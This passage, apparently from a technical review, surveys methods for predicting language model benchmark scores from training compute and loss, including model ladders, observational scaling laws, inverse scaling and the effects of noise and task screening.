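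Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, found that aggregate scores were easier to predict than scores on single tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes Owen's method as fitting sigmoids to BIG-bench and MMLU scores as a function of loss estimated from scale. A scaling law supplies the loss, so the method can predict scores from scale without measuring loss. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that Owen pooled public models from different families, which may differ in how efficiently they use compute.

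OpenAI avoided that problem by using only its own models, and it made its forecast before it knew the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prediction of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that solve it. OpenAI assumed that

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k).

The left-hand side is zero if every attempt succeeds, and 0.69 if the model solves each problem half the time. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then fitted the curve to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training.

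The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where GPT-4 scored very close to the predicted curve. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. This is unusually good evidence because OpenAI registered the forecast in advance, so nobody could adjust the formula to fit the result. But OpenAI did not publish the size of the errors or GPT-4's compute. It also limited the method to problems that every model used to fit the curve could solve at least once, given enough attempts, so the forecast did not cover problems where GPT-4 might have gained an ability that all the smaller models lacked.

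It's not clear that others could extrapolate so far. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested a similar formula by fitting it to models trained with less compute and checking its forecast for the model trained with the most. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. When the fit included only models below that range, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI's success over a factor of 1,000 may be partly due to its earlier work on making its training behave the same way at every size.

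### By way of a loss

The alternative is to first predict the loss on a benchmark's correct answers (the task loss) from scale, and then predict the score from the task loss. Wei and colleagues found that small models' task loss can improve even while their scores are flat, so small models are still useful for these predictions.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the largest example. Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, and identified the compute-optimal model at each budget. It fitted a line relating compute to the loss on the correct answers in ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and then a sigmoid relating that loss to accuracy. The second fit also included the Llama 2 models, which were trained with far more compute than the small runs but used a different data mix and tokenizer. Together,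 the two fits slightly underestimated the accuracy of the 405-billion-parameter model, which was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

To see what can go wrong, take an invented benchmark with four answer options. A series of small runs gives a task loss of 1.0 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 0.7 at 10²², and the fitted law is

L = 0.4 + 0.6 × (C / 10²⁰)^(−0.15).

For a large run at 10²⁴ FLOP, the law predicts a loss of 0.55. The second step converts loss to a score in percent:

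score = 25 + 75 / (1 + e^(10(L − 0.55))).

At a loss of 0.55 the exponent is zero, so the predicted score is 25 + 75/2 = 62.5%.

Suppose the first step predicts a loss of 0.57 for a model whose true loss will be 0.55. The effect on the predicted score depends on where the model falls on the sigmoid. The table shows the same error on three benchmarks that differ only in difficulty, meaning the loss at which their sigmoids reach the halfway point.

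| Invented benchmark | Halfway point | Score at true loss (0.55) | Score at predicted loss (0.57) | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.55 | 62.5% | 58.8% | 3.7 |
| Hard | 0.15 | 26.3% | 26.1% | 0.2 |

The error in the predicted score is roughly the error in the predicted loss times the slope of the sigmoid. The slope is steepest at the curve's halfway point, where it equals the curve's height times the steepness constant, divided by four. Here that is 75 × 10 / 4, or about 1.9 points of score for every 0.01 of loss. Near the top or bottom of the curve, the same error in the loss barely changes the score, so an accurate score forecast there is weak evidence that the loss was predicted correctly.

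The Llama 3 forecast for ARC Challenge may be a weak test of the method. After post-training, the 405B model scored 96.9% on this benchmark. If the pretrained model also scored near the ceiling, the sigmoid relating loss to accuracy was almost flat there, so even a fairly large error in the predicted loss would barely have changed the predicted score. Meta shows the forecast for only this benchmark and gives no numerical error.

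### The model ladder

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed public test of the two-step method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They tried to predict scores on each of eight benchmarks for two models in the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. Both models are heavily over-trained relative to the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

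Their "ladder" was a set of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size separately on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. A grid like this makes it possible to separate the effect of parameters from that of tokens. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models.

For the first step, Bhagia and colleagues used the Hoffmann formula, but fitted it to the loss on each benchmark's correct answers instead of the loss on general text. They measured this loss per byte of text, which reduces the influence of the tokenizer. For the second step, they fitted a sigmoid to about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy. These pairs came from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, of sixteen models.

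The average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 points for the 13-billion-parameter model, but errors varied widely between benchmarks. The table gives results for the larger model. The middle column, calculated from the published sigmoids, shows how many points the score moves when the loss changes by 0.01 at the steepest part of the curve.

| Benchmark | Error in predicted loss | Points per 0.01 of loss, at steepest | Final error in points |
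|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.2% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 2.7% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 3.6% | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.5% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.9% | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 16.0% | 0.7 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.4% | 1.2 | 11.1 |

The loss prediction was worst on CommonsenseQA, but the final score was off by only 3.5 points because the benchmark's sigmoid is shallow. On ARC-Challenge, the loss error was half as large, but the score was off by 11 points. HellaSwag has the steepest curve in the table, so an accurate score depended on a very good loss prediction, which it had. On OpenBookQA, the loss prediction was almost exactly right, so nearly all the error came from the second step.

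Bhagia and colleagues also tried an intermediate loss that takes all the answer options into account, because accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends on the losses of the wrong answers as well as the right one. This loss tracked accuracy better in the second step, but its values fell in such a narrow range that it amplified errors more. On PIQA, it drops only from 0.69 to 0.65 as accuracy rises from random guessing to 83%. An error of 0.6% in the loss became an error of 2.9% in the predicted accuracy, and the forecasts for MMLU were off by 9 to 10 points.

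They also tried using compute alone, instead of parameters and tokens, in the first step. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the error in predicting MMLU loss rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. Predictions improved for the two ARC benchmarks but got worse for most of the others, as one would expect when a single number represents both compute-optimal and over-trained models.

The accuracy of the predictions also depends on how much compute goes into the ladder. With the full ladder, the relative error for the 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU was 1.3%. When Bhagia and colleagues kept only enough small runs to make up 0.1% of that model's compute, the error rose to about 12%. Adding larger models to a ladder improved predictions more than training the small ones for longer. In a harder test, they used the same ladder to predict the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens,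 which took over 200 times as much compute as the entire ladder. Errors were higher overall, but those on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa stayed within 3 points.

### Predicting an average

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted the average error rate over 17 benchmarks instead of predicting each benchmark separately. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three web datasets, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter.

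Loss remained predictable when models were over-trained. On a logarithmic plot of compute against loss (minus its floor), models trained on 20 tokens per parameter fell on a straight line, as did those trained on 320 or 640. The lines were nearly parallel, and more over-training raised them. A formula with one shared slope and an adjustable height, fitted to small runs, predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%. Training that model took 300 times as much compute as all the small runs combined.

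To get from loss to average error, they used an exponential function:

error = ε − k e^(−γL).

The constant ε is the error of a very bad model. As the loss L falls, the exponential term grows and the error drops at an increasing rate. If γ were 2, for example, each further fall of 0.1 in the loss would reduce the error by 22% more than the previous one did. Since perplexity is e^L, the gap between ε and the error is a power law in perplexity. Unlike a sigmoid, the curve doesn't level off as the error gets close to zero, which is reasonable for models that are still far from perfect on most of the tasks.

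The forecast for a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens was very accurate for the average across tasks but poor for most individual tasks. Accuracy here is measured by relative error, which is the forecast's error as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% |
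| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% |

The 0.05% error is partly luck, because it depends on including a 1.4-billion-parameter model in the second fit. Without that model, the error rises to 10.6%. For the over-trained model with 900 billion tokens, the predicted average was off by 3.6%. Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a suite of 46 because small models could already do them to some extent. A later reanalysis found much less regularity in individual tasks.

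The relationship between loss and average score has held up in newer work. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several training strategies for when fresh data is scarce. Average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve when plotted against loss on held-out text, regardless of training strategy or model size.

### Using other developers' models

All these methods require training a set of small models, which most researchers can't afford. Ruan and colleagues used public models instead. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, and looked for combinations of scores that summarise the differences between models.

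Principal component analysis, the technique they used, finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models, then the one that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The first combination was close to an overall average and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together the three accounted for about 97%. Epoch AI's index summarizes a model in one number, which on these benchmarks would keep most of the information but not all.

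Within a family, each of these capability factors rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ log C + ν.

Each model family has its own constants θ and ν. One developer may need three times as much compute as another to reach the same S, because of worse data or methods, but under the formula both models then have the same capabilities. The last step predicts scores on a harder benchmark from the factors, using the same sigmoid for every family. Ruan and colleagues express the result in Llama 2 equivalents, meaning the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to be as capable.

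Ruan and colleagues tested their formula by fitting it to the 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama 2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicting the scores of the 30 larger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, both of which Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent. The capability factors predicted the larger models' scores well, and much better than training compute did. In another test, the factors predicted GPT-4's success rate on tasks that require actions over many rounds, using only data from weaker models. Ruan and colleagues also registered their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B. The formulas again predicted the scores well.

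Ruan and colleagues needed Llama 3.1-405B's scores on the standard benchmarks to place it on their curve, so the model already had to exist. Their method shows that a model's results on difficult tests can be predicted from its results on ordinary ones. To forecast an untrained model, one would also have to know its family's θ and ν and assume that the next model will follow the same line. The scale axis works within each family, and the comparison with raw compute shows how much accuracy is lost when a single compute curve has to cover all families.

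### One step or two?

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the detour through loss does more harm than good. Working at Apple, they trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, in 130 experiments, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. With the ratio fixed at 20 tokens per parameter, they found that a formula with two constants was enough:

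−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero on multiple-choice tests. This is almost the formula OpenAI used for GPT-4, except that OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates and Krajewski and colleagues take the logarithm of the average score.

The formula produces an S-shaped curve without using a sigmoid function. If the left-hand side is 4 for a small model and halves with every tenfold increase in compute, accuracy rises from 2% to 14%, 37%, 61%, 78% and then 88%. The gains are largest in the middle and shrink towards the top.

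Krajewski and colleagues fitted four kinds of law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used them to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average errors were:

| Method | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Direct, power law with two constants | 1.5 |
| Direct, curve with a bend and more constants | 2.0 |
| Two-step, linear second step | 4.4 |
| Two-step, sigmoid second step | 4.7 |

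A separate list in the paper gives results by benchmark, with an average of 2.0 points for the two-constant law and a range from 0.5 on SciQ to 5.6 on the mathematics test GSM8K. The curve with more constants fitted the small runs better than the simple law did, but predicted the large ones slightly worse. Krajewski and colleagues blame the two-step results on mistakes in the predicted loss, which grow when they pass through the second curve, as in the invented example above.

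Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. When they merged their two steps into a single formula, the average error rose to more than 30 points for both target models. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted curve did not change with model size.

The two results are compatible, because the single-step formulas were so different. Bhagia and colleagues tried to fit seven constants to the final results of 16 models, then extrapolated to models with 80 to 200 times the compute of their largest ladder run. In their two-step version, they could use checkpoints from the middle of training to fit the sigmoid, which gave them far more data. Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to dozens of runs at one ratio of tokens to parameters, and extrapolated much less far. Their experiment is good evidence that a simple direct law is better when a developer can do many runs close to the target.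 It doesn't show which method is better for a long extrapolation from runs that use little compute.

The direct approach can also handle over-training if compute gives way to separate terms for parameters and tokens:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β.

This is the Hoffmann formula without the floor, since a perfect score is possible in principle. Krajewski and colleagues tested it on their largest runs and on those with 160 tokens per parameter, and the average error was 1.8 points. They also extended the simple law to predict the chance of solving a programming problem at least once in k tries, given the training compute and k. Models with more training compute benefited more from extra attempts.

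Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, applied the two-step approach to a larger model to find the best mix of training data. The model was a mixture-of-experts with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active. They fitted the law relating loss to model size and data mix on models with at most 7 billion parameters, 150 million of them active. They then predicted each of 14 benchmark scores from the losses on many validation sets, because a benchmark such as MMLU draws on several abilities. The recommended mixes improved the large model's benchmark results by up to 3% over other methods, and the search took about half the compute. This shows that the forecasts could be used to rank data mixes correctly at a larger scale, which is easier than predicting the scores.

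### Conditions for success

The middle column compares the target's training compute with that of the largest run used in the fit. The longest extrapolations also have the least information about error.

| Forecast | Compute ratio | Published error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4 on HumanEval | at least 1,000 | no figure; "very accurate" on the group shown |
| Meta: Llama 3.1-405B on ARC Challenge | 3,800 for the first step, about 50 for the second | no figure; slightly too low |
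| Bhagia and colleagues: 13-billion model, eight benchmarks | about 200 | 4.2 points on average, up to 11.1 |
| Gadre and colleagues: 6.9-billion model, average of 17 tasks | about 20 | 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate |
| Krajewski and colleagues: twelve benchmarks | up to 6.7 | 1.5 to 2.0 points on average |

Nearly all of these forecasts relied on a single training recipe. The ladder models had the same architecture and data mix as their targets, and OpenAI used the same methodology throughout. A forecast can fail completely if the recipe changes. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4, a collection of web pages, instead of a mix that included code and mathematics, scores on general benchmarks still followed smooth curves, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance level however much compute they added. Post-training also changes the recipe. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the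 Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that it can shift scores substantially while pretraining compute stays the same. Most of these forecasts are for models that have only been pretrained.

Averaging helps for two reasons. First, it reduces sampling error, which is larger on benchmarks with fewer questions. A model that gets half the questions right has a standard error of 2.2 points on OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions, and 0.4 points on MMLU, which has 14,042. Bhagia and colleagues found that the benchmarks whose loss fluctuated most between the last few checkpoints of a small model also tended to have the largest errors in the second step, so a developer can tell in advance which forecasts to distrust. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also found much more variation in benchmark results than in loss, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Second, errors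 on different tasks partly cancel out. This is how Gadre and colleagues could predict the average almost perfectly while being far off on HellaSwag, so an accurate average doesn't show that the forecast for any particular ability is accurate.

The small models also have to score above chance already. Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks on which a model with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance. Krajewski and colleagues dropped runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, and found that extrapolation became reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which varied by task. Ruan and colleagues relaxed this condition the most, basing some forecasts on models that scored only slightly above chance.

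Sometimes changing the test format is enough to meet the condition. In the ladder experiments, Bhagia and colleagues measured each model's loss on the full text of every answer option and counted the option with the lowest loss as the model's choice, because even small models beat chance that way. When the prompt listed all the options and the model had to reply with a letter, small models scored no better than chance, and the ability appeared only at several billion parameters. To forecast MMLU scores in that format, Bhagia and colleagues had to use checkpoints from the target models themselves. The forecasts were within half a point, but they required first completing about half of the 7-billion-parameter model's training and a quarter of the 13-billion-parameter model's.

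## On which tasks does the prediction fail?

Gadre and colleagues predicted the average over only 17 of the 46 tasks they tested. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used the published results of the same models to examine all 46 tasks individually. For each task, they plotted accuracy against loss on held-out text, fitted the exponential curve from the original study, and classified the shape of the plot. Accuracy improved smoothly on only 18 tasks (39%). The plots for the other 28 each had one of five irregular shapes.

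The table below gives an example of each shape. The example from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, comes from the reanalysis, and the others come from two studies of different models. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary (autoregressive) models, which write one token after another, with diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. It tested the best model at each of five compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, on eleven benchmarks. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) compared 56 public models.

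| Shape | What performance does as models improve | Example | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises, with little variation around the trend | HellaSwag: 29%, 30%, 34%, 37%, 40% for ordinary models | Wang and colleagues |
| Inverse | Falls | BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage | Wang and colleagues |
| Nonmonotonic | Switches between rising and falling | CommonsenseQA | Lourie and colleagues |
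| Noisy | Rises, but varies greatly around the trend | COPA, 100 questions about cause and effect | Wang and colleagues |
| Trendless | Stays flat, or varies too much to show a trend | WinoGrande: 50.8% at the largest budget, against 50% for guessing | Wang and colleagues |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | MMLU: flat up to about 3 × 10²² FLOP, then a sharp rise | Wu and Lo |

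The 39% figure is rough because Lourie and colleagues set no numerical criteria for the shapes. They concede that researchers might disagree about particular tasks, but reply that they might disagree about formal criteria too. The result also depends on the models tested, none of which had more than 6.9 billion parameters. If all of them guess on a task, it appears to have no trend, even if a larger model would do better.

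Sorting curves after all the results are in also doesn't test a forecast. A breakthrough task may follow a sigmoid closely, but the sigmoid is hard to fit before the rise begins. A smooth curve doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. HellaSwag rises steadily in the table, yet Gadre and colleagues' forecasts for it were far off.

Some irregularities come from errors in the testing rather than from the models. Lourie and colleagues left Social IQa out of their analysis because the testing software behind at least some of the original results had an incorrect answer key.

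### One task, two studies

Ten of the tasks also appear in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, so Lourie and colleagues could check whether performance on each task scaled the same way in both studies. They took 200 checkpoints from the Magnusson study, covering five model sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five training corpora and eight points in training, and measured the loss of both sets of models on the same text. Performance on at least three of the ten tasks scaled differently in the two studies.

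Results on CommonsenseQA differed the most between the two studies. Accuracy went up and down in the first study but followed a clean scaling law in the second. The studies used different architectures, prompts and numbers of worked examples, and the first gave fewer answer choices per question. Any of these differences could explain the change. MMLU accuracy improved in both studies, but the curves had different shapes and very different amounts of noise.

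Accuracy on BoolQ showed a trend in the first study but not in the second. Lourie and colleagues attribute the difference to the second study's models, which covered too narrow a range of losses. If accuracy rose by 10 points for every nat that the loss fell, models whose losses differed by only 0.2 nats would differ in accuracy by about 2 points, which ordinary noise can hide. BoolQ may therefore be less irregular than it looked. But in a third study, by Wang and colleagues, accuracy on BoolQ fell with compute.

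### The choice of held-out text

When a developer plots task scores against loss, the choice of text used to measure the loss can reverse the apparent ranking of two training corpora. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on the web pages of C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mix. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss on C4 text, but the C4 models did better at a given loss on code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models looked much better when it was measured on the code.

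The likely reason is that RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 very little. Three invented models show how this could reverse a ranking:

| Invented model | Loss on web text | Loss on code | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained on web pages | 3.0 | 3.0 | 20% |
| Large, trained on web pages | 2.5 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Small, trained on web pages and code | 3.0 | 2.0 | 25% |

At a web-text loss of 3.0, the model trained on the mixed corpus scores 25% and the one trained on web pages scores 20%, so the mixed corpus looks better. At a code loss of 2.0, the web pages look better, with a score of 40% against 25%, but only because a model that has seen little code must be very good in general to predict code that well. A developer can't tell from either comparison which corpus gives the higher score for the same compute.

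Loss predicts capability less reliably when models are trained on different data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds to capability, even across architectures and tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data are the same.

### Why wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice accuracy is harder to predict than loss even when the training data and the test format stay the same. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause by tracing how individual questions were scored, using five families of open models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

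The calculation starts with the log-probability a model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could have written. Exponentiating this gives the probability, and dividing that by the total probability of all the listed options gives the right answer's share. The model gets the question right if this share is larger than any other option's.

For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely each of these quantities followed training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability had a rank correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The same was true of the plain probability, because exponentiating doesn't change the order of the models. The right answer's share had a correlation above 0.75 for only about 40% of the questions, and the correlations for accuracy were weaker still. The other benchmarks showed a similar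 pattern.

Predictability drops at the step that brings in the wrong answers. Here is an invented question with four options, answered by three models from one family:

| Model | Right answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Loss on right answer | Share of right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.22 | 40% | correct |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 37% | wrong |
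| Large | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.20 | 67% | correct |

The probability of the right answer rises by a factor of two and a half from the small model to the medium one. The medium model still gets the question wrong, because the probability of wrong answer A rises even more. The loss on the right answer improves steadily and does not reflect the wrong answer. If many questions follow the same pattern at about the same scale, the benchmark score dips and then recovers.

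Wrong answers gain probability because question writers make them plausible, and larger models are better at recognising plausible text. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers usually rise together as compute increases. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

Differences in how a model splits probability among the wrong answers don't necessarily cancel out over a whole benchmark. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on every four-option question. If the three wrong answers get 0.2 each, the model scores 100%. If one of them always gets 0.5, the model scores zero. The model is always right when the right answer's probability is above 0.5 and always wrong when it is below 0.25, so the split affects the score only on questions between those limits.

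Finer-grained metrics have the same problem if they also depend on the wrong answers. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities for the options and the ideal ones (1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest), so lower is better. In the example, it worsens from 0.50 to 0.67 and then improves to 0.18. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it followed compute no better than the right answer's share of the probability did.

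They suggest predicting the probability of each wrong answer on each question, but don't know whether such predictions would be accurate enough. Bhagia and colleagues got a better fit from a loss covering all the options, which also suggests that the probabilities of wrong answers matter. This explanation applies only to multiple-choice tests, so it can't account for irregular scores on tests where a model writes its own answer.

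### Larger models that do worse

On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones across a wide range of scale, because they are more likely to give a particular wrong answer. Researchers call this inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) collected 11 such tasks through a competition, the Inverse Scaling Prize.

One task on which the prediction fails, hindsight neglect, asks whether a person was right to take a bet. For example, someone with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 takes the bet and wins. The expected result is a loss of $89, so the right answer is no. The prompt first shows several solved examples, but in all of them the good bets win and the bad ones lose. A model could learn from these examples to calculate expected value, or just to check whether the person won. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models start near chance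 on this task and fall below it at around 10²² FLOP. A score below chance means that the larger models have learned the wrong rule.

The prediction fails on a small minority of tasks. According to *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), 12 of the 204 tasks in BIG-bench showed inverse scaling, where larger models do worse than smaller ones, often because of quirks in the tasks. The paper's own analysis found inverse scaling in 7.7% of benchmark problems.

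Some of the downward trends turn upward again at larger scales. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2023) that these tasks contain an easier "distractor task", which models learn first. NeQA, for example, negates ordinary science questions. A very small model guesses. A somewhat larger one can answer the original question but overlooks the "not", so it does worse than guessing. A still larger one can answer the question with the "not" included.

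Wu and Lo found a similar mistake on an MMLU question about which way heat doesn't flow under the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² FLOP gave it an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four options. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't" in the question.

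They then sorted all 14,042 MMLU questions into ten groups by how well models below that level of compute had done on them. Performance on the hardest questions fell with scale and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out while they ran in opposite directions, which could explain why the overall score stayed flat before its sharp rise. Part of this pattern may come from the sorting, because a question counted as hard if smaller models did badly on it, so their average on the hard group was bound to be low.

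Inverse scaling still occurs in recent models, at least in those that process images. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compares smaller and larger vision-language models in four families and finds inverse scaling on 13 subtasks in at least three families, and on another 29 in exactly two. The 13 include jigsaw puzzles, detecting forged images and organic chemistry, but only reasoning about several views of a scene showed the effect in all four. With so many subtasks and pairs of models, some reversals would occur by chance, so those that recur across families are the most convincing.

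It is less clear whether recent models still show inverse scaling on the original prize tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of them, prompting the models to reason at different lengths. Accuracy mostly rose or stayed flat with longer reasoning, and on NeQA it stayed flat for all three models. But the experiment varied inference compute, so it can't show whether a model with more parameters or more training would do worse than a smaller one from the same family.

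### Extrapolating past a bend

A formula fitted to one side of a U-shaped curve can't predict the other side, however well it fits. Lourie and colleagues, citing Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023), call the turning point a structural break, meaning that the function that describes one part of the curve doesn't describe the rest.

Suppose a score in percent follows

- score = 25 − 3x, when x is below b,
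- score = 25 − 3b + s(x − b), when x is above b,

where x is the number of tenfold increases in compute above 10²⁰ FLOP. The break is at b, and s is the slope beyond it. Let b be 2, so that the break comes at 10²² FLOP.

| Compute | If s = −3 (no bend) | If s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 25% | 25% |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 22% | 22% |
| 10²² FLOP | 19% | 19% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 16% | 39% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 13% | 59% |

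A researcher with a budget of 10²² FLOP can't distinguish the two cases, because s doesn't affect any score up to that budget. Training a hundred more small models would make the estimate of the first slope more precise but wouldn't help estimate s. Real curves usually bend gradually, so the last few scores before the turn may show a slight change, but a point or two of noise is enough to hide it.

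More flexible formulas don't solve this. They can describe a bend once there are results on both sides of it, but before then the data don't determine the extra constants. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) counts the work of Caballero and colleagues among several attempts to capture irregular scaling with more complex formulas, and concludes that reliable prediction is still a challenge.

A forecaster can do better by getting more information from the small models. Wu and Lo fit separate curves to easy and hard questions, extend both, average them and convert the result to accuracy. When fitted to models below the threshold, this method predicted the sharp rise in accuracy on MMLU, while a sigmoid fitted to the same models didn't. But Wu and Lo located the threshold from the full curve, and they chose a flexible formula for the easy questions and a simple U-shaped one for the hard questions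 because they had already seen those shapes. The test therefore doesn't show that the method would have worked in advance.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) instead makes the test easier. It adds different amounts of hints to a hard benchmark, so that small models that would otherwise score zero can solve some of the questions. It then fits accuracy as a joint function of compute and the level of hints, and uses the fit to forecast how a large model will score without hints. The median error was 4.3 percentage points, against 21 for a standard scaling law. This is a large improvement for breakthrough tasks, where small models' original scores contain almost no information. The method works only if hints affect small and large models in a regular way, and a forecaster can't check this on the unhinted benchmark until a model can do it.

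### Noise and screening

A benchmark can also look irregular because it has too few questions. If a model's true accuracy is p and there are n questions, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At 65% accuracy on 100 questions, a score has a standard error of 4.8 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 6.7 points if their errors are independent, so a real gain of 5 points can easily look like a loss. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

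Wang and colleagues screened their eleven benchmarks for problems of this kind and dropped three. On WinoGrande, models stayed at chance at every compute budget. On BoolQ, accuracy fell as compute rose. Accuracy on COPA improved with compute, but COPA has only 100 questions and a standard error of 4.8 points, while no other benchmark's was above 2. If they had kept COPA with the remaining eight benchmarks, it would have contributed about two-thirds of the variance of the average.

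The screening suits the purpose of ranking different kinds of model, because a benchmark on which every model guesses can't distinguish between them. But it also makes the published curve steeper. The average of ordinary models on the remaining eight benchmarks rises from 36.5% at the smallest budget to 44.5% at the largest, a gain of 8 points. If the three dropped benchmarks had no net change between them, the gain over all eleven would be 5.8 points. The curve shows how performance grows on tasks that improve at this scale, but not how common such tasks are.

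Screening can even create a trend where there is none. Suppose a large model is no better than a small one on many benchmarks, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The measured differences will then have a standard error of 2.8 points. If a researcher keeps only the benchmarks where the large model leads by more than that, about 16% will remain, and they will show an average gain of 4.3 points. The gain would disappear on new questions. This is probably a minor problem for Wang and colleagues, who averaged over ten kinds of model and kept benchmarks where scores rose by well over the standard error.

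Screening tasks by their full trend, including the results of the largest models, makes forecasts look better than they would have been, because a forecaster wouldn't have those results yet. Gadre and colleagues chose their 17 tasks by the scores of a small model, which a forecaster can do before training a large one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* mentions methods that group tasks to isolate a predictable subset. Even when these methods work, the forecast covers only that subset.

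### Smooth averages of irregular tasks

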